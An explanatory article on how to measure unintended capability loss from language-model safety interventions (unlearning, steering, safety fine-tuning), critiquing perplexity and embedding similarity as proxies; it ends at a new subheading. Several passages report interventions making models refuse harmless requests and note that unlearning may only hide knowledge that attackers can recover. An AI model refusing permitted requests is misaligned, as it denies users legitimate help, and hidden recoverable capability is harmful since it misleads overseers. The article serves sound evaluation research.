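# Measuring capability damage from safety interventions with weak automatic metrics

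## Safety interventions and the damage they can do

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to a language model to reduce harmful behaviour or knowledge. The main kinds are unlearning, activation steering and safety fine-tuning. All of them act on internal mechanisms that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, so a change meant to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent can also make it worse at school chemistry, or at something with no visible connection to chemistry. Capability damage is this kind of unintended loss of ability.

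Testing a model broadly is slow and expensive, so developers often look for damage with a weak metric, meaning a cheap automatic score that stands in for capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. Embedding similarity measures how close two answers are once an encoder has turned them into vectors. A narrow benchmark covers one or two skills. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), steering is usually checked only after the fact, on a few hand-picked metrics. A cheap check is fine in itself, but it is hard to know what one can conclude from a good score.

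### Tokens, probabilities and benchmarks

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Decoding settings control how the program picks. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often.

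The model's layers lie between the input and the probabilities. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. The activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed once training has set them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K contains school math word problems. A program can score a multiple-choice question by extracting the chosen letter from the model's written answer, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, which requires no written answer. The two methods can give different results for the same model.

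### How the interventions work

Unlearning starts from a forget set, the material the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the material it should keep. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had been trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every deletion would cost far too much, so practical methods approximate that result. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text of the forget set less probable. Since a probability can always shrink further, the process has no natural stopping point and can quickly ruin the whole model. A variant called negative preference optimisation diverges far more slowly.

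The retain set is there as a counterweight. Training then minimises a sum,

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

where L_forget falls as the forget set becomes less probable, L_retain rises as the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ fixes the balance between them. Some methods use the ordinary prediction error on the retain set as the second term. Others use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and so penalise any drift of the modified model's next-token probabilities away from those of the original model. Either way, the direct protection extends only as far as the retain set does. For knowledge in neither set, developers have to hope that the protection carries over.

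Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector for a token at some layer, v is a vector associated with a behaviour, and α is the steering strength. A common way of finding v is contrastive activation addition, in which researchers feed the model pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one its opposite, and average the differences between their activations. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used 275 such pairs for refusal and 900 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away. The same α can be a small change in one layer and a large one in another, because the typical size of activations differs between layers and models. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided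 by the average length of the unsteered activations, which makes strengths comparable.

Safety fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the behaviour developers want. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two ways, each time on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. In the supervised version, they taught the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. In the other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt came with a preferred and a rejected answer, and training made the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The preferred answer was a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful reply for harmless ones, where the rejected answer was a refusal, because a model rewarded only for refusing may learn to refuse everything. Training lowered the average harmfulness score of the model's answers to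 jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past its refusals) from 0.65 to 0.05.

The reported damage from such changes varies widely. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of steering and related methods, cites falls of as much as 15 to 20% on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, but also work in which strong steering at a single layer did no visible harm. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two small Gemma models. Any steering method that produced stronger expression of the target concept than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall. On the larger model, one of the stronger methods raised expression of the concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised degradation of 0.12 across the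 other measures.

The direction of a steering vector only weakly predicts what else it will change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured how steering one behaviour shifts others, for 67 behaviours in three models, and found that the similarity between two steering vectors accounted for at most 23% of the coupling. Raj also found geometry to be only a modest guide. An unrelated direction is therefore weak evidence that a vector is harmless. The paper also introduces a different way to forecast side effects, which ranks them before anyone applies the vector and predicts whether each behaviour will grow stronger or weaker. These results concern behaviours rather than skills, so a developer worried about a skill such as arithmetic still has to test it.

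### Intended loss and damage

Some safety interventions are meant to make a model worse at something. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to make public. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the unfiltered data. This loss was intended, and a developer who wanted a safer model would count it as a success or consider it too small. If the same filtering had lowered the model's score in unrelated mathematics by 9.5 points, that loss would have been damage. The same distinction applies to unlearning, which is done after training.

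Only a comparison with a version that differs from the release in the filtering, and as far as possible in nothing else, can isolate the filtering's effect. Comparing K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, K3, can hide that effect because K3.1 Pro also had much more training. K3 solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks and K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many, which could make the filtering appear to have done nothing. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the figures for the filtered and unfiltered versions "a rare with-and-without comparison" and explains that Moonshot removed security data at two stages of training while keeping general coding tasks. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi blog claims "consistent gains in every domain", but those are gains over K3. The filtering could still have weakened ordinary programming, a skill close to hacking, with the extra training more than making up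 for the loss. Neither Constantin nor Maier gives a programming or mathematics score for the unfiltered version.

Intended losses are harder to distinguish from damage in unlearning. A developer who wants a model to forget how to culture a dangerous virus may or may not mind if it also forgets how to culture a harmless one. The only way to prevent the distinction from being changed after the test is to write down beforehand which losses the intervention is meant to cause.

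### Why a score falls

Suppose a model's score on a mathematics benchmark drops ten points after a safety intervention that was not meant to affect it. The obvious explanation is that the model's weights no longer support the calculation and that only new training would restore the ability.

An intervention may also hide a capability without removing it. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only suppress its expression, and they review growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge suppress it in practice. A hidden capability is absent from ordinary answers but returns under elicitation (better prompts, repeated sampling or a little training), so a benchmark score cannot distinguish it from one that has been removed. An attacker may therefore recover forget-set knowledge that the developer believed deleted, though the developer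 may also be able to recover a harmless skill that the intervention suppressed.

Safety interventions can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Some unlearning methods train the model to answer questions about the forget set with "I don't know", and it can start giving that answer to unrelated questions too. Pan and colleagues tested for something close to this with 480 held-out prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to mistake for harmful ones. The score, which drops when the model treats a harmless request as harmful, fell from 0.957 before the supervised training to 0.881 after the largest amount of it. A refusal helps the user no more than lost knowledge would, but it has a different remedy, and anyone who reads the answers can see it.

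Finally, the intervention may have changed the answer format. If the scoring program looks for a single letter and the modified model writes "The correct option is the second", the program marks a right answer wrong. *Angular Steering* (2025) introduced a method of rotating activations instead of adding a vector to them. The researchers rotated the activations through a full circle in steps of ten degrees and ran a suite of shortened benchmarks at each step. Accuracy mostly held up, and often exceeded that of the unsteered model, but it varied from one angle to the next, which they attributed to the scoring's sensitivity to formatting. For one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy fell on all the benchmarks together between 160 and 280 degrees, and the researchers suspected real interference between features inside the model. It is worth reading the raw answers before treating a drop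 on one test at one setting as damage, but formatting is a less likely explanation when every test drops over a wide range of settings.

These causes can also occur together, and a stable score does not rule them out. Bartoszcze and colleagues point out that MMLU's multiple-choice format is poorly suited to detecting degradation from steering. A model may still rank the right option above the others when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

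### Setting up the comparison

To attribute a drop in score to the intervention, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same. This means running the original and modified models on the same prompts, so that neither gets easier questions, and comparing their scores. Yang and colleagues do this for each of their side-effect measures, after adjusting the scales so that higher is always better. They calculate the side effect as the original model's average score minus the modified model's, so a positive number means degradation. A score the developer published for the original model can't replace running that model again, because the developer may have worded the prompts differently or shown the model some worked examples first.

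Both runs must also use the same decoding settings, system prompt and limit on answer length. Otherwise a change in temperature can look like a change in ability, and a limit that cuts off long solutions in only one run will look like a loss of mathematical ability.

Even with identical settings, two runs of the same model rarely agree on every question. If a model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the program samples its answers, two runs will disagree on that question about half the time. Bartoszcze and colleagues cite a study in which steering towards short-sighted choices left the two options almost equally likely, so any difference between steered and unsteered answers depended largely on sampling. Running the original model twice shows how much the score varies without any intervention. If the modified model's score differs from the original's by no more than this,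 the difference is not evidence of damage, but it doesn't rule damage out either, because a noisy test can hide a real loss.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning of the steering strength α, in which too small a value leaves behaviour unchanged and too large a value degrades performance. A claim of no damage at a single strength is therefore hard to interpret, because the intervention may have been too weak to have any effect. Testing several strengths, and reporting the intended effect and the side effects at each, rules this out. Raj tested nine values of α from −2 to 2, including zero, the unsteered model. Yang and colleagues found that the intended effect and the side effects generally grow together as the strength increases.

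Other interventions have their own equivalents of α, such as the weight λ in unlearning or the amount of training. Pan and colleagues varied how many examples of each jailbreak the model saw. On the harmless prompts, the supervised model scored 0.984 after ten examples, which was better than the original, then 0.963 after 80 and 0.881 after 160. An evaluator who stopped at 80 would have correctly reported no damage to the model trained on 80 examples, but would have missed the drop at 160.

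Testing many strengths makes it easy to pick one that only happened to look harmless. Raj guarded against this by choosing the strength on one batch of questions, then testing that same strength on fresh ones. The chosen strength was the one with the largest behavioural effect for which none of three benchmarks (MMLU, a science test and a test of everyday reasoning) fell by more than a set limit, with a margin for statistical error. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings kept both their behavioural effect and their capability on the fresh questions. The share was 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five. Claims of almost no damage are thus the most likely to fail when retested. Settings that passed all three benchmarks could still degrade abilities that none of them covered.

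Another control for steering is to add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and to the same tokens. Any large enough vector will disturb the model. If the random vector does as much harm as the steering vector, the harm comes from the size of the disturbance, and a smaller α or another layer might avoid it. If the steering vector does more harm, something about its direction is responsible, perhaps because the model uses the same direction for a skill the developer wants to keep. A single random vector may be unusually harmless or harmful, so it is better to try several.

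A stricter control keeps the original examples but shuffles the labels that mark which answer shows the behaviour, so the resulting vector comes from the same kind of text but no longer points at the behaviour. Yang and colleagues built their control this way, and Raj used both kinds. The shuffled vector tends to be short, because the two groups of examples now resemble each other, so the evaluator has to rescale it to the real vector's length for a fair comparison. In Raj's experiments the real vectors changed behaviour far more than the controls did, which shows that the intended effect is specific to the direction. The evaluator can check whether the damage is also specific to the direction by running the capability tests with both the real and the control vectors.

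### A claim that rests on perplexity

Published checks are often much less thorough than this. Pan and colleagues studied the internal geometry of refusal and checked general ability only in a short appendix. They used Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with sample answers, and computed each model's perplexity only on the answers. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. The original model had a perplexity of 7.10, compared with 6.59 after supervised safety fine-tuning and 8.42 after DPO. Subtracting certain directions from the supervised model's activations gave three further perplexities, between 7.04 and 7.32.

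The caption describes lower perplexity as "better retention of general capabilities". On this reading, DPO substantially damaged those capabilities, while the subtractions "generally preserve the model's foundational capabilities". The appendix has no tests of mathematics, programming or factual knowledge to compare with the perplexities.

Read the same way, the figures would suggest that supervised training improved the model, since it lowered perplexity by about 7%, whereas DPO raised it by 19%. But the supervised training consisted of labelling prompts as safe or unsafe, which would not normally be expected to improve general ability. The order is also reversed on the harmless prompts, where the DPO model scored 0.983 at 160 examples and the supervised model scored 0.881. These scores and perplexity measure different things, and they may also come from different stages of training, because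 the perplexity table does not show how many examples each model had seen.

The supervised model assigned Alpaca's answers a higher probability than the original model did, while the model trained with DPO assigned them a lower one. Whether these changes show that the supervised model kept all of the original's abilities, or that the DPO model lost anything beyond a fit to Alpaca's phrasing, depends on what perplexity is sensitive to.

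## Perplexity: what it measures and what it misses

To compute a model's perplexity on a text, a program runs the text through the model, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and combines these probabilities into one number:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the token at position i. The exponent is the average negative log-probability, also called the loss or log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. When a token becomes one nat harder to predict, its probability falls to about 37% of what it was.

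Suppose a text begins "She poured the" and the program scores the next four tokens, "tea into a cup".

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 1/8 | 2.079 |
| into | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| a | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| cup | 1/4 | 1.386 |

The average loss is 1.386 nats, which gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a modified model halves the probability of "cup", the perplexity rises to 4.76. If it also doubles the probability of "a", the perplexity returns to 4, although two of the four predictions have changed.

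Changes in perplexity are easier to interpret as changes in its logarithm, the average loss per token. In the figures from Pan and colleagues, perplexity rises from 7.10 to 8.42 after DPO, an increase of 0.17 nats per token, and falls from 7.10 to 6.59 after supervised training, a decrease of 0.07 nats per token.

Different model families split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has fewer but harder predictions to make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the obvious obstacles to comparing developers by perplexity. A safety intervention normally doesn't change the tokenization, so an evaluator can compare the original and modified models directly if the text, the amount of preceding context and the tokens counted stay the same. It is also better to average the losses of all the tokens and then exponentiate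 once than to average the perplexities of separate sentences, which gives a few very surprising sentences most of the weight.

### One name, three measurements

Papers use the word "perplexity" for measurements that differ in who wrote the text and which model predicts it.

| Measurement | Author of the text | Model that predicts it | What a rise can indicate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
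| Fixed-text perplexity | Usually people, before the test | The modified model | Broken language modelling, or a change of style | Loss confined to a few tokens |
| Scoring-model perplexity | The modified model | A separate, often small, model | Garbled or unusual writing | Fluent errors and repetition |
| Original-model perplexity | The modified model | The original model | Departure from the original model's habits | Errors that the original model also rates as likely |

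Pan and colleagues measured fixed-text perplexity, as did OpenAI when it published figures for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that none of them had seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses those figures. Fixed-text perplexity is calculated from the probabilities the modified model assigns to existing text, so the model doesn't write anything. A model can therefore predict Wikipedia well and still write poor answers, for instance because each small mistake becomes part of the context for the next token.

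Scoring-model perplexity and original-model perplexity are computed on text the modified model writes, so they also depend on the prompts and decoding settings. Lowering the temperature makes the text more predictable, which lowers both perplexities even though the model hasn't changed. Readers can't interpret a reported perplexity unless the paper names both the text and the model predicting it.

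### What the average hides

Suppose an intervention raises the loss on 1% of the tokens in a text by one nat and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss rises by 0.01 nats, so a perplexity of 7.10 becomes 7.10 × e^0.01, or about 7.17, a change few readers would call damage. But if the affected tokens are the results of calculations, a digit that the model used to predict with 90% probability now gets 33%, and the model may get most long calculations wrong.

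A harmless change could also produce a perplexity of 7.17, so perplexity alone can't distinguish it from a harmful one. If every token's probability fell by 1% of its value, the average loss would rise by the same 0.01 nats, but hardly any answer would change.

An evaluator can still detect a rise this small by subtracting the two models' losses token by token, which removes the large variation between easy and hard tokens. If the losses on the unaffected 99% of tokens still move up or down at random by about 0.3 nats, and these movements are independent, then the average difference over 10,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.003 nats. A rise of 0.01 nats is about three times that, which is enough to show that something changed but not whether the change matters.

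In a long text, averaging can hide an outright failure. If a model gives the correct final token a probability of 0.001, that token adds 6.9 nats to the total loss but only 0.007 to the average over 1,000 tokens. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved that if a language model of the usual design can copy one string of 0s and 1s with certainty at every length, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero as they get longer. They also asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to copy strings of 0s and strings of 0s that ended in a single 1. As the strings grew, the log-perplexities of the two kinds converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted a line break too early, but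 the trend matched the proof.

An evaluator can make such damage easier to detect by averaging the loss over only the tokens that depend on a particular ability. For arithmetic, this means running correct worked solutions through both models and averaging the loss over the results alone. For factual knowledge, the evaluator would average over names and dates. In the example above, where 1% of the tokens became one nat harder to predict, the perplexity of those tokens alone would rise by a factor of 2.7, which would be easy to notice. But the evaluator has to decide in advance which abilities to test, and perplexity was attractive mainly because it seemed to make that choice unnecessary.

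Even on the right tokens, accuracy can change while loss stays the same, because perplexity doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.4 and each of the three wrong options 0.2, so it answers correctly. After an intervention, the right option still has 0.4, but one wrong option has 0.5 and the other two have 0.05 each. The model now answers wrongly, although its loss on the right answer is still 0.92 nats.

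Perplexity can also rise when accuracy improves. Veličković and colleagues analysed a simple case in which a model chooses between two options and always gives its choice the same probability c. If it is right in a share a of cases, its loss is

L = −a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns its choices 80% probability has an average loss of 0.50 nats. One that is right 85% of the time and assigns its choices 99% probability has an average loss of 0.70 nats, because each error has a loss of 4.6 nats. Selecting by perplexity would favour the less accurate model. Safety fine-tuning can easily alter confidence in this way. If it only sharpened all of a model's probabilities, every answer at temperature zero would stay the same, but the perplexity would change. The higher perplexity that Pan and colleagues found after DPO might partly reflect a change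 in confidence.

### Does random noise cancel out?

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) make a more general argument against perplexity. They studied models compressed by storing their weights with less precision to save memory. Compression raised the log-probability of some tokens and lowered that of others, roughly symmetrically. They argue that any amount of symmetric noise leaves perplexity unchanged, because perplexity depends only on the average log-probability.

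Perplexity can stay the same while a model's top predictions get worse. One experiment added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B's chat version. Without noise, 61.3% of tokens in a Wikipedia text matched the model's top choice. That share fell to 58.2%, 42.5% and 21.5% with noise of standard deviation 1, 3 and 5, while perplexity stayed at 5.70.

The argument holds for the logged values, since adding noise with an average of zero to a list of numbers leaves their average about the same. But the noisy values are no longer the logarithms of probabilities, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one and these don't. A model with noisy internals would still produce probabilities that add up to one. It computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total.

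Let the noise on each logit be independent, with an average of zero and variance σ². The loss on the token that actually came next is the logarithm of the total minus that token's own logit. The noise on the token's own logit averages out. The noise in the total does not, because an exponential gains more from an upward push than it loses from an equal downward one. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

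expected rise in loss ≈ (σ²/2) · (1 − Σ pⱼ²)

where pⱼ is the original probability of token j and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The bracket is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and close to one when many tokens share it.

Symmetric noise therefore does raise perplexity. For noise of this kind, the expected rise in loss equals the expected KL divergence between the original and the noisy distribution. Dutta and colleagues report divergences of 0.20, 1.86 and 5.67 for the same experiment. If those come from properly rescaled probabilities on similar text, the real perplexities would have been about 7.0, 37 and 1,650 instead of 5.70. An evaluator would have noticed at least the last two.

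For small noise, their practical conclusion still holds. With σ = 0.1 and Σ pⱼ² = 0.5, the loss rises by 0.0025 nats, which raises a perplexity of 7.10 to 7.12. The same noise has a 39% chance of reversing a choice between two options with probabilities of 51% and 49%. Noise can therefore change many close decisions while barely changing perplexity.

Safety interventions can also cause less random changes that cancel out in perplexity. Fine-tuning might make the common words in a text slightly easier to predict because their style resembles the training examples, while making facts harder to predict. If half the tokens get 0.05 nats easier and a twentieth get 0.5 nats harder, perplexity stays the same. Dutta and colleagues recommend also reporting the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. KL divergence is never negative at any position in the text, so changes in opposite directions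 add up. But improvements increase it just as losses do.

### Detecting collapse

Perplexity is much better at detecting massive damage. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested it on model editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a single fact and so resembles unlearning on a very small scale. They found that one edit could ruin a whole model. After an edit with the ROME method taught GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model generated only meaningless text.

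Running benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so the researchers looked for a faster substitute. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B to obtain 23 perplexity levels for each model. Twenty were spaced as evenly as possible between the original model's perplexity and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. They computed fixed-text perplexity on 1,000 sentences from books, news, Wikipedia and other websites, then ran three benchmarks on each version of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and six on each version of Llama.

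Models with higher perplexity generally had lower scores. The rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, were reported as strong, and all were significant at the 1% level. The correlations were weaker on two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0, because scores there dropped to the level of guessing early on and could not fall further as perplexity kept rising.

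Perplexity also detected damage better than locality, a more targeted check of whether a model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same after an edit. One edit of GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score even though perplexity had risen from 68 to 6,275 and accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, was 55%. Another edit scored zero on locality but left the model intact. Measuring perplexity on just 50 sentences took little enough compute to repeat after each of tens of thousands of separate edits. Using a perplexity of 1,000 as the threshold, Yang, Sun and colleagues found 77 edits from one dataset that made GPT-2 XL collapse, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama.

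These correlations are convincing because they cover a wide range of perplexities, but they are weak evidence about small differences. The original Llama model had a perplexity of 37.25 on these sentences. Twenty evenly spaced levels between that and 1,000 are about 50 apart, so the first clearly damaged version would be near 85, a rise of more than 0.8 nats per token. A developer comparing perplexities of 7.10 and 7.17 is looking at a change about eighty times smaller. A rank correlation over 23 models is also insensitive to the order of the best few. If the four least damaged models were ranked in exactly reverse order and the other nineteen correctly, the correlation would still be 0.99. The paper stays within these limits by proposing perplexity for monitoring drastic changes, and explicitly not for precise comparisons between models.

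Its results for Llama after a series of 107 ordinary edits include one possible case of subtle loss. The figures below are percentages, except for perplexity. ROME, MEMIT and MEND are editing methods.

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | MMLU (part) | LAMBADA | Natural Questions | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.25 | 78.5 | 57.1 | 36.9 | 68.1 | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 78.0 | 56.6 | 36.8 | 67.3 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
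| MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7 | 47.5 | 28.3 | 49.2 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 51.6 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After the ROME edits, perplexity rose by less than 1%, but all six scores fell slightly, and the two question-answering scores each fell by about 7% of their original value. The table has no margins of error, and some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, we would expect this pattern if the edits had slightly damaged factual recall and the average had diluted the loss.

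The model's perplexity of 99.8 after MEMIT would have correctly indicated damage, but not which abilities were affected. The model kept most of its physical common sense but lost nearly all its ability to answer factual questions without a supporting text.

### Loss and ability after post-training

Developers have good reason to trust loss during pretraining, when a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and lower loss goes with greater ability. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), at Anthropic, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

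Small differences in perplexity matter. Cotra and Denain calculate that log-perplexity on OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Code and ordinary prose have different typical losses, so these figures don't translate directly into a threshold for damage, but they suggest that a rise of 0.01 nats is not negligible just because it looks small.

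Safety interventions come after pretraining, however, when pretraining loss tracks capability much less closely. Post-training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 on the same scale, an internal Anthropic index. Mowshowitz similarly infers from OpenAI's figures that nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, came from post-training, because pretraining loss changed little.

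These comparisons use each model's loss before post-training, which by definition cannot change afterwards, so they do not show how perplexity would have behaved on the finished models. They do show that ability can improve greatly without any change in pretraining loss, and it would be surprising if it could not also decline that way.

Dutta and colleagues provide a little evidence about finished models. They report a perplexity of 4.57 for the base version of Llama 2 13B and 5.70 for the chat version, apparently on the same Wikipedia text. That is a rise of 0.22 nats per token, more than DPO caused in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. Although the chat version was considerably worse at predicting encyclopaedia text, its score on the academic questions in MMLU was only 1.7 points lower (53.5% against 55.2%). It may have lost some ability, but most of the rise in perplexity is probably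 because a chat model is tuned for conversation.

The same explanation could account for the DPO model's perplexity of 8.42 on Alpaca's answers. Training that favours one way of answering makes other ways less probable, including Alpaca's phrasing. An evaluator could test this by measuring both models' perplexity on several kinds of text, such as encyclopaedia articles, program code and worked mathematics, with the results of calculations measured separately. If only the chat-style answers became harder to predict, style would be the likely cause. A rise concentrated in the results of calculations would suggest damaged arithmetic and justify a proper mathematics test.

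### Scoring what the modified model writes

Fixed-text perplexity can also miss damage from steering, because a steered model may write badly and still predict other people's text well. Researchers therefore also run the modified model's answers through a scoring model and treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. This can detect the jumbled words that excessive steering sometimes produces, because any competent language model gives a random sequence of words a low probability. But other properties of the text also affect the score.

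*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested perplexity as a measure of quality by using GPT-2 large to score 2,786 texts from carefully written Wikipedia articles. The texts were all good, so a sound measure should have given them similar scores, but their perplexities averaged 412 with a standard deviation of 3,546.

Length explained part of the variation in perplexity. Many texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, while longer ones generally scored lower, and scores became fairly stable above 100 tokens. One sentence about Nero's rulings had a perplexity of 77.3, and another about his wish for popularity had 187.9. Joined together, they had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either alone, because the first sentence makes the second easier to predict. A modified model can therefore look less fluent than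 the original just because its answers are shorter.

Repetition had a stronger effect, and it improved the scores when it should have worsened them. When the researchers repeated the last ten tokens of each text once, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 36, and only 2.4% of the texts got a worse score. With twelve repetitions it fell to 4.84. Once a phrase has appeared, a language model gives it a high probability of appearing again, and a long run of these predictable tokens outweighs the earlier text in the average. Damaged models often fail by repeating themselves, and this can give their output a better perplexity score.

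Removing only the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5 in a version of the test that also included very short texts. A limit on answer length can therefore create a difference in perplexity unrelated to ability if it cuts off one model's last full stop more often than the other's.

A low score can also mean that a text is unusually predictable. Paneru (2026), in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, trained models to rewrite AI-generated passages in a human style and scored 1,390 results with GPT-2. The human originals had a perplexity of 23.69, compared with 27.15 for rewrites by BART-large (406 million parameters) and 9.03 for those by Mistral 7B. Mistral's passages were longer than the human originals, averaging 78 words against 51, and their vocabulary was less varied. Different words made up 51% of the total, compared with 78% in the human text, though the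 greater length explains part of that gap. Paneru treats scores far below the human value as a possible sign of text that is too smooth. An evaluator of safety interventions can do the same by using the original model's answers to the same prompts as the reference, and reading the text when perplexity moves far in either direction.

Correctness is even harder to measure with perplexity. Suppose the original model solves 17 × 24 by writing 340 + 68 = 408, and the modified model writes 340 + 78 = 418. The two solutions are nearly identical in form and wording, and a small scoring model that can't multiply gives 68 and 78 similar probabilities. Because 340 + 78 does equal 418, even a scoring model that can add would give the wrong answer a high probability. The wrong solution may score better overall if its other sentences use more common phrases.

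A scoring model that can multiply does penalize the error, but only at one token. If it assigns a probability of 95% to the correct digit and 0.1% to the wrong one, the mistake adds 6.9 nats to the total loss. Averaged over a 200-token answer, that is 0.034 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 3.5%. A change of wording could easily have a larger effect.

The original model is often the best available scorer for this purpose, because it had whatever ability the intervention may have damaged. Its perplexity on the modified model's answers mixes two quantities, though. If the modified model samples at temperature one from its full distribution, then on average

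loss of the original model = loss of the modified model on its own text + KL divergence

The evaluator can measure both models' losses on the modified model's answers and subtract one from the other. If the original model's loss is 1.2 nats per token and the modified model's is 0.9, the two models differ by 0.3 nats per token on the kind of text the modified model now writes. Without the subtraction, a modified model that had become more monotonous could appear closer to the original than it was.

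Repetition remains a problem because the original model will also predict the next round of a loop once the loop has started. The divergence also includes every difference, whether or not it is undesirable. A refusal the developer intended, a better explanation, a wrong answer and a correct answer in new words can all be improbable under the original model. Embedding similarity tries to handle the last case by comparing meanings.

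## Embedding similarity between old and new answers

Embedding similarity compares the vectors, or embeddings, that an encoder produces for two answers. Developers train sentence encoders on pairs of texts, so that texts with related meanings get similar embeddings and unrelated texts get different ones. A program then computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

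Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on their directions. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine of 1, (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings usually have several hundred entries. Here, the formula compares the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the modified model. It can also compare two steering vectors or measure how close a topic is to an unlearned subject.

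*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) uses this metric to evaluate unlearning. It embeds the model's answers from before and after unlearning with Sentence-BERT, an encoder built for comparing sentences, counts negative cosines as zero, and treats a low score as a sign that the meaning has drifted. Drift may be damage if the question is about the retain set. Unlearning is meant to change answers about the forget set, but a low score there could come from a polite refusal, an invented answer or gibberish.

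### Matching token by token

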